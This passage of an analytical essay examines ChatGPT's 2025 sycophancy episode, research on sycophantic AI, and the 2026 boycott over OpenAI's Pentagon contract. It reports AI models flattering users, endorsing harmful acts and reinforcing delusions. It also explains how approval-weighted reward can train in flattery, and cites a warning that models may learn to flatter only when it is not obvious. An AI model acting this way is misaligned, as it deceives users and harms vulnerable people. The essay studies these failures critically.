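The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried the candidate by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH to everyone anyway, on Friday 25 April.

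OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes a vaguer warning. It says some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The employees' account implies that, because users liked the model, OpenAI released it with a fault its own staff had named, whereas the company's account implies that it failed to investigate a concern nobody had pinned down. Either way, OpenAI put good A/B results ahead of its testers' concerns, a decision it described as "the wrong call".

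OpenAI's pre-release checks also did not include a test for sycophancy. Its published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already included the rule, quoted by Fortune, that the assistant is there to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Askell and colleagues had warned that developers may not know how safe their own products are, and that was partly true here. But Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could probably have known more than it did.

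Users started complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described asking ChatGPT for comments on an outline, which it called "amazing" and "a game-changer". Goldman admitted to enjoying the praise before wondering whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea.

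By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

Flattery this crude is an experience quality, because anyone who typed in a bad idea and got a compliment could see the fault and knew which product had it. Customers also got the change they wanted by complaining rather than by leaving. Two days is too short for many monthly subscriptions to lapse, and neither the Times nor OpenAI mentions cancellations.

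### The version that stayed

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, said that GG's behaviour was more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG was also better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. Users would have noticed worse code, but they were much less likely to notice that ChatGPT was slightly too agreeable about their plans.

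Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described a similar problem in training. He told Goldman that a developer trying to teach a model not to flatter may instead teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious". Adler was warning about training methods in general, not reporting a finding about GG. But a developer that relies on complaints to find flattery will have the same problem, because users complain about the flattery they recognise.

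GG remained the default for hundreds of millions of people a day. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that the world was a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that a formula the recruiter had invented would break the internet. These are only the cases reporters found, and there is no comparison group, so they can't show how many crises ChatGPT caused or how much flattery contributed.

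Complaints are a poor warning system for this kind of harm. The first sign that reached OpenAI's leaders, in March 2025, was a series of emails praising ChatGPT from people who said it understood them as no person ever had. Someone who spends hours every day talking to ChatGPT about a formula they believe will change the world also looks like an excellent customer in daily usage figures.

OpenAI could have looked for such cases in its logs, but its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. The company had studied the subject with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and following 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use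 ChatGPT more, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about treating frequent use as a sign that the product is good for its users.

### GPT-5 and the campaign for GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and the American non-profit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental-health problems and giving advice suited to them. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

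After the release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Although the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, it shows how many people can be affected by how a model behaves in situations that almost no other user will see.

Some users disliked GPT-5, the safer model. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o the day GPT-5 arrived, and Platformer reported a large backlash, though it considered GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing. Users complained that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman as writing on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all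 on 4o."

Flattery does not fully explain why these customers wanted GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) later said that they had asked for more time to move creative work to the new model, and that they liked GPT-4o's style and warmth. An assistant can be warm and still tell people they are wrong. OpenAI had also removed the old model without notice, which annoys customers of any product. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, cite an analysis of about 1,500 posts on X that traced the protest to both practical dependence on GPT-4o and emotional attachment to it. In their own study of 668,000 Reddit posts, opinion recovered when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Even so, the share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the share for Anthropic fell from 49% to 27% over the last two years of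 that period. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, though, and those who complain do not necessarily cancel their subscriptions.

In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an urgent message to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's messages described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set several goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

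The goal of 5% more daily users was not an instruction to bring flattery back, since a company can also attract users by making a better product. Still, staff learned from the message that the safer model was a commercial problem, when they had already been asked to increase daily users. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cites a Wall Street Journal report, published shortly before the release of GPT-5.2, that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism took this to mean more engagement, even if that made the model more sycophantic. That may be right, but "user signals" could also include users' long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI had promised in the spring to give more weight.

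OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated this to be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times had reported hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make the number several hundred thousand.

The 0.1% is also a poor measure of how many people like an agreeable assistant. Since August, only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it themselves. If, hypothetically, one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Meanwhile, OpenAI had given its hundreds of millions of other users some of what the protesters, a small group of devoted customers, wanted. It said the protesters' feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

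Some business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page. Software developers could still use it through the company's programming interface. The campaign was still going in October 2026, when 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that OpenAI was due to shut off the earliest version still available to developers on 23 October. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could keep it without the company having to run it.

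OpenAI seems to be trying to keep ChatGPT's warmth while reducing its flattery. According to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*, Altman agreed in 2026 that users value ChatGPT's "humanity" most, and the company cut back on "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. In October, PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict people when there was good reason. Some users still say that it flatters as much as ever. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* tried five ways of provoking flattery and disagreed, though five attempts are more likely to catch obvious flattery than subtle flattery.

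### Do people prefer to be flattered?

We can't tell from HH's success in A/B tests whether flattery brought people back, because HH also differed from earlier versions in other ways, including its use of memory and more recent information. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They added a third experiment in the version published in *Science* in March 2026.

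They began by measuring how often 11 models approved of what users said they had done or planned to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and more than 6,000 statements describing harmful or irresponsible acts. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, they calculated

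endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies),

leaving out replies that took no explicit position. For the Reddit posts, they simply had each model say whether the writer was in the wrong.

The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes, although the researchers had picked only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. On the advice requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the journal version gives the models' rate as 48% higher on average. Its charts label this as a difference from the human rate, so it apparently means 48 percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%. The headline finding, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do (50% in the 2025 version), is probably also a difference in percentage points.

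These tests used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the April 2025 update, so ChatGPT was already flattering users, though more mildly. Rival products also flattered users, so a customer who left ChatGPT for this reason might not have found anything much better. Developers have since replaced all 11 models, and these rates may not hold for the newer ones.

In the first experiment, 804 Americans imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. Each person read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a reply in the same style that agreed with the Reddit users. In the second, 800 people discussed a real, fairly minor conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and was instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants in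 both experiments then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how the average answers of people who got the flattering version differed from the other group's.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
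| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made people more sure of themselves and less inclined to apologise, and they liked that chatbot better. They often didn't recognise the flattery, and called the chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the critical one. An impartial opinion is therefore close to a credence good, because someone who wants one can't tell from the reply whether they have received it.

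The third experiment had 801 participants. The researchers told some that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI had written every reply. People trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery affected their judgement about equally in both groups. Making the tone warmer or more neutral didn't significantly change this effect. For OpenAI, which has tried to separate warmth from flattery, this suggests that the harm comes from what the assistant approves of and that making it sound colder wouldn't help much.

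The main weakness is that, in the conversations about real conflicts, the experiments compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to call the person's behaviour unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Most people would probably prefer praise to that. They might like a balanced adviser just as much as a flatterer, but the experiments didn't test this. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured willingness to return only by asking people after one conversation.

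The choice of human baseline has also drawn criticism. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepted that sycophancy is a predictable by-product of training on user preferences but questioned the methods, including the use of highly rated online comments and expert replies to represent human judgement (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2026). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on whether people see the AI as an adviser, an editor or an assistant, and that no single baseline is perfect. The choice of baseline affects how sycophantic the models look, but it has little bearing on the experiments, which compared randomly assigned groups.

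OpenAI's A/B tests recorded what people did, but the model had changed in several ways at once. Cheng and colleagues changed much less in their experiments but recorded only intentions. Kirk and colleagues also found that people preferred models whose training had made them more sycophantic. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that flattery attracts users in the short run.

### How approval becomes product design

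OpenAI's second account explains how such a preference gets into a model. In a stage of training called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developer decides how to weight the several reward signals that make up the score, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

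Suppose there are only two signals, a main one for quality and another for user approval, each scored from 0 to 1. A candid reply to a bad business plan gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.8. If approval has a weight of 20%, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.64. If approval has a weight of 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. In this example, the model starts learning to flatter once the weight of approval passes 40%, even though nobody at the company decided it should.

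The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

A/B testing was badly suited to catching the mistake because it checked whether users liked the answers, which was also what the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. OpenAI's other tests didn't depend on users' approval, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. The testers who judged tone had noticed something was off, but OpenAI overruled them.

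After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. These changes are sensible, but the company makes and enforces them itself, and customers can't see whether it keeps to them when a growth target is at risk.

### Users who dislike flattery

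Some evidence suggests that users do not always reward the more flattering product. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users tested for sycophancy by putting the same request to Claude or Gemini, submitting ideas they knew were bad, or asking a question twice with a different slant to see whether the answer changed. One gave ChatGPT deliberately weak startup plans and found that it supported every one.

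Many of these people were annoyed, and some told ChatGPT to be more critical. But others, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought affirmation and found it helpful. The researchers conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake. They found posts by searching for words related to flattery, so they can't estimate what share of all users notice sycophancy. Few people in Awan and colleagues' survey complained of it. Testing an assistant by giving it bad ideas also takes more effort than most people are likely to make.

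Short-term approval may also predict loyalty poorly. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. HH was popular in the A/B tests but unpopular within days of its general release. One possible reason is that people in a trial see only the compliments addressed to them, whereas after the release they could see on social media that the model flattered everyone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. If so, a developer that expects to keep its customers for years has a commercial reason to limit flattery. Neither the A/B tests nor the experiments lasted long enough to show whether flattery reduces loyalty.

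OpenAI also released the safer model, GPT-5, as the default and eventually retired GPT-4o despite protests from people who were paying for it. It would have done neither if it had only followed its most devoted customers. However, the pressure for a safer model seems to have come largely from inside the company, from reports of users in crisis and, from August 2025, from lawsuits over deaths, rather than from customers choosing a safer product.

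### When the less safe version gains users

The reputation condition compares what a developer saves by cutting safety, s, with what it can expect to lose, p × q × V. It assumes that an unsafe product's only attraction for the developer is its lower cost. HH was attractive because people came back to it more often. The condition therefore needs another term, g, for the extra profit from users whom the less safe version attracts or keeps:

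s + g < p × q × V.

The invented developer from earlier has future profit worth $5 billion and would lose 3% of it, or $150 million, if the fault became known. If flattery saves the developer nothing, so that s is zero, but raises future profit by 1%, or $50 million, a chance of exposure above one in three is enough to deter the developer. If flattery raises future profit by 4%, or $200 million, the developer gains even when exposure is certain.

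This overstates the temptation if exposure forces the developer to withdraw the product, because the gain then stops. HH was on general release for only a few days and can't have earned OpenAI much, but subtle flattery can go on for months. A low chance of exposure therefore weakens discipline both by making the penalty less likely and by giving the developer longer to collect the gain.

Exposure may not drive customers away either. People who campaigned for GPT-4o could easily have read that it was sycophantic, and they still wanted it. For them, publicity about the fault did not raise q, the share of profit lost through exposure, and the developer risked losing their business by fixing it. Better information would help the users who test ChatGPT with bad business plans, but it would not make everyone choose the more candid assistant.

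OpenAI's published totals don't clearly show how many users it lost over the two controversies. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update and 800 million by the autumn. The last official figure, from January 2026, was still 800 million, so growth had apparently slowed. According to The Decoder, Altman told employees in February that growth was back above 10% a month. Disappointment with GPT-5 may have contributed to the slowdown, but Google's models were also improving quickly, and the totals don't show whether people left because ChatGPT flattered them or because it had stopped.

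## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over its Pentagon agreement

Users complained loudly about ChatGPT's flattery, but there is no clear sign that many left over it. Some did leave in late February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the American military. Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon's terms. Several companies that estimate app and website use tracked the boycott, so it is probably the best-measured attempt by AI customers to punish a developer. It is an odd test of whether consumers reward safety, though, because the agreement did not change ChatGPT itself.

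### What Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, it was until recently the only company of its kind approved for use in classified military systems. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without human oversight. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to phase out the company's technology within six months. Hegseth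 called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label usually kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract. The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, the phrase Anthropic had rejected, with some limits. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon may not use them for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Most of these limits restate existing law and policy, although OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to them as they stand today, even if the law later changes.

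OpenAI relied more on practical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud, which it said rules out building them into a fully autonomous weapon. It would also run its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. The company claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, began before the Pentagon agreement. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to public records showing that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. More than 17,000 people had signed pledges to cancel. In early February, QuitGPT said on its website that the boycott would end when OpenAI's executives committed to stop all donations to Trump, the Republicans and the technology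 industry's political fund. The campaign also criticised OpenAI's lobbying for data centres and its move away from being a charity. The Pentagon agreement gave the campaign another grievance and a much larger audience. QuitGPT continued to ask people to cancel their subscriptions, stop using ChatGPT and tell others.

### The first week's figures

The widely quoted numbers come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the changes below for the United States, each compared with the day before.

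| Measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | not given | +295% | not given |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | not given | +775% | +100% |

The 295% rise means that almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but it doesn't show what share of users deleted it. Lee doesn't give the number of deletions, so the calculation here uses a made-up rate as an illustration. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of data from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb, puts ChatGPT's American app users at about 64 million in May. If one in a thousand of them deletes the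 app on an ordinary day, that is 64,000 deletions. A 295% rise would bring that to about 253,000, or 0.4% of app users.

One day is too short to judge by, however. Deletions averaged three times their normal level over the first four days, and *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower analysis (Huang, 2026), found that they peaked at about the same level in the week of 9 to 15 March. If deletions had stayed at that level for all 16 days, the extra deletions in this example would come to about two million, or 3% of American app users, which would be a real but limited loss. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people who delete it can still use the website.

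ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% and then 5%, but they had risen 14% on Friday, so they ended up only about 6% below Thursday's level. Meanwhile, Claude's downloads doubled in two days.

The weekend probably explains some of the drop in use. People use ChatGPT for work and school, so a 13% fall in daily users from a Friday to a Saturday is hard to interpret without knowing the usual change between those days. Lee also reports that ChatGPT's American daily users were down only 2% from the previous week. Visits to its website were down 17%, but the dates given suggest that this figure compares a Sunday with the Monday before. Claude's visits rose 6% on the same comparison, so the weekend may not explain the whole drop.

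Lee says that ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday 2 March, 480% more than on Sunday. Working backwards through the percentages gives roughly 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. A few thousand is a lot for an app that normally gets about 50 a day, but the reviewers are a small group, and some of them may never have been customers.

Claude could gain so much while ChatGPT lost so little because ChatGPT was far larger. Its worldwide mobile audience was 60 times Claude's, according to Lee, so if 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%. A boycott of a market leader can therefore greatly expand a small rival's business while barely affecting the leader's.

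### How many people took part

On 2 March, Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported the campaign's claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. Within days the claim had risen to 2.5 million. According to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), this count included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or only shared news of the boycott on social media. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if every participant had been a user and had left, it would have lost under 0.3% of its users.

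The number of people who actually cancelled is unknown. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a discussion of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that visitors to the campaign's website could tick several boxes, only one of which was for having cancelled a subscription. The total apparently included everyone who ticked any of them. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reports a campaign claim of 1.5 million cancelled paid subscriptions, but Farrant had given the same number a few days earlier for all kinds of action combined, so someone may have confused the two. By June the campaign claimed four million. Its site described this total as based on signatures, social-media share counts and "credible app usage data", and the campaign told Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* nothing that would establish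 how many people had cancelled.

Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates the revenue OpenAI would lose in a much larger exodus. If ten million users left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, worth about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue OpenAI was aiming for in 2026. The 5% may be too low, since the campaign was aimed at paying subscribers. When a free user leaves, OpenAI saves the cost of answering their questions but loses someone who might have seen adverts or subscribed later.

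### Users, visits and sessions

Judging whether the effect lasted requires data on market share. Published estimates of ChatGPT's share in 2026 range from about 46% to 81%, mainly because they count different things.

Sensor Tower (2026) counts the unique monthly users of each assistant's app and website. By that measure, ChatGPT's share had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May (Mehta, 2026, *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time*). Similarweb's figures in Momentic's summary cover visits to seven assistants' websites but exclude apps. The consultancy Graphite combines web visits with app sessions and estimates that ChatGPT has more than 81% of the total among six assistants (EconoTimes, 2026, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*).

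| Estimate | What it counts | Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower, from Mehta | Users of apps and websites | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Similarweb, from Momentic | Visits to websites | October | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Graphite, from EconoTimes | Sessions in apps and on websites | September | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

A person who opens Gemini once a month and ChatGPT ten times a day counts as one user of each in the first row but adds hundreds of sessions to ChatGPT's count in the last. Graphite estimated 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, when Similarweb recorded about 5.9 billion visits to the website, so roughly nine in ten sessions must have been in the app. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* therefore argues that reports based only on web data miss most AI use.

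ChatGPT's share of users can also fall when nobody leaves. Mehta gives 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. The published shares fit these numbers if Sensor Tower adds up every assistant's users, counting a person with two assistants twice. If 100 people used only ChatGPT and 50 of them also started using Gemini, ChatGPT's share would drop from 100% to 67%, although it would still have all 100 users. The surveys found enough people using more than one assistant that this effect could explain a good part of ChatGPT's lost share.

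Statcounter's figures, which put ChatGPT's share at 80% in September and 52% in October, are not useful here. Momentic thinks they track how often an assistant sends people to other websites, which has little to do with how often people use it.

None of the three main estimates counts paying subscribers, the customers whose departure would hurt OpenAI most directly.

### After March

Claude's gains lasted. Its website had 290 million visits in February, 614 million in March and 824 million in April, then about a billion a month through the summer. If people had tried Claude for a week in protest and then returned to ChatGPT, visits would have fallen back by April.

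ChatGPT's losses are much harder to find. Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, but ChatGPT led every day after that, though by less than before. In May, ChatGPT became the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February and 1.2 billion in late September. Monthly visits to ChatGPT's website stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026, with no sudden drop in March. In the United States, where the boycott was centred, the site had 14% more visits in October than a year earlier.

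These results are compatible because Claude's extra 324 million visits in March equal only 5 or 6% of ChatGPT's monthly total. Even if all of them had replaced visits to ChatGPT, the loss would have been easy to miss in a total that varies by more than that anyway. Many of the extra visits probably came from people who kept using ChatGPT or had never used it.

Graphite found that ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 through June 2026 and began to rise again only in July. The flat period started long before the public knew about the Pentagon agreement, though ChatGPT might still have grown faster without the boycott. None of these estimates track the people who deleted ChatGPT in March, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many came back.

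### Other reasons for ChatGPT's falling share

ChatGPT was losing market share well before the boycott. Three weeks before the agreement, Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that ChatGPT's share of the app market had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year, based on figures from Apptopia, another tracking company. Gemini and Grok had both gained share.

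Sensor Tower's data allow a rough estimate of how much the boycott added to ChatGPT's loss of market share. Digital Applied (2026) gives the share as 65.3% in December 2024, 52.8% in December 2025 and 46.4% in May 2026. At the 2025 rate of decline, a little over one point a month, it would have reached about 47.6% by May without a boycott, 1.2 points above the actual figure. Extending the 2025 trend is a crude forecast, and much else happened in those five months, but it suggests that ChatGPT would have dropped below half of the market in 2026 anyway, perhaps a month or two later.

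Similarweb's figures show a similar pattern for ChatGPT. Its share of web visits fell 8.6 points between October 2025 and January 2026 and another 9.8 points between January and April. It then stopped falling and recovered 3.7 points from May to September.

Most of the market share ChatGPT lost went to Google, which had no part in the dispute. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by 23 percentage points in the year to May 2026, and Claude's growth accounts for about seven of those points. Gemini took most of the rest, helped by its place in Google's search engine, Android phones and office software.

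Claude's share of web visits was 2.3% in both October and January, but had risen to 8.2% by April. The Pentagon dispute is one of several possible causes. Another is the Super Bowl adverts Anthropic ran in February, which mocked OpenAI for putting advertising into ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude's app ranked 42nd in Apple's store before these adverts and stayed in the top ten after them. But Lee's figures imply a rank below 20th on 22 February, in which case the dispute could account for more of the climb. The two reports may use different charts.

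OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT that month, so some people who left in March may have left because of the adverts. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both spending far more on advertising than a year before. Claude was popular with programmers too. Alberto cites figures giving Anthropic 54% of business spending on AI for coding, against OpenAI's 21%. Claude's visits rose another 24% in October 2026, when there was no boycott, after Anthropic had released three new models in a little over two weeks.

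The timing is the best evidence that the dispute mattered. Claude's downloads jumped 37% and 51% on the two days when it was leading the news, weeks after the Super Bowl, and a gradual cause would not produce such a sudden rise. But millions of people learned from the news that Claude existed, as well as what Anthropic had refused. Some might have downloaded it out of curiosity and stayed because they found it good. Gemini's American downloads also rose 9% over the same two days, more than its usual 2%, which fits a general search for alternatives to ChatGPT. My best guess is that the dispute caused most of the sudden rise in Claude's downloads and a minor part of ChatGPT's decline over the year.

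### Why OpenAI changed the contract

On 2 March, three days after announcing the agreement, OpenAI published new clauses. They bar the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The original clause covered only "private information", and government lawyers could argue that location records on sale to anyone are not private. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models without a new agreement.

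The amendment did not change the clause on autonomous weapons. It forbids "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover information about Americans collected in a search for something else. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's muddled statements that week had only raised more questions.

Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed. In remarks quoted by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said the company had been trying to calm the dispute but that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

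Lost revenue alone is unlikely to have forced the change. Three days of cancellations cost OpenAI very little, though its managers could see them at once and may have feared many more. Many people also complained publicly. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* mentions a Reddit post urging people to cancel that received 30,000 upvotes. OpenAI also learned from the complaints what to fix.

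OpenAI's staff probably had at least as much influence as its customers. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* says that employees publicly questioned the deal, and credits both them and the departing users with getting the company's attention. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* notes that Altman announced the new clauses in a memo to employees before posting it on X. He also planned an all-staff meeting for the next day. An AI researcher who resigns is much harder to replace than a customer who cancels a $20 subscription, and Anthropic would have been glad to hire some of OpenAI's researchers.

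The Pentagon also had to agree, which was politically easier because the government had just banned Anthropic from federal work and needed another supplier. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, so it gave up little by putting this in writing. Anthropic had asked for something similar and been punished, which suggests that the dispute was partly about who sets the limits.

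Customers may have mattered most by making the protest visible. Claude's rise to the top of Apple's chart gave reporters a simple story and gave OpenAI's employees a sign that outsiders shared their doubts. But OpenAI kept the contract, and the amendment did not address the political donations that QuitGPT had originally asked OpenAI's executives to stop.

### What users were judging

People who left ChatGPT were reacting to OpenAI's public agreement with the Pentagon. Within a day, they could read its main clauses, or a summary, and compare them with what Anthropic had refused. They didn't need to know how either company's models behave. No test result had changed, and the dispute gave no evidence of which assistant was less likely to flatter its users, give dangerous medical advice or help a fraudster.

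The dispute did involve one question about the models themselves, which was whether they are reliable enough for war. Amodei said they were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that language models make too many mistakes for any use where lives are at stake. She also blamed Anthropic for years of exaggerating what such systems can do. In her view, both companies' models were unsuitable for such uses, so a customer who switched had not chosen a more reliable product.

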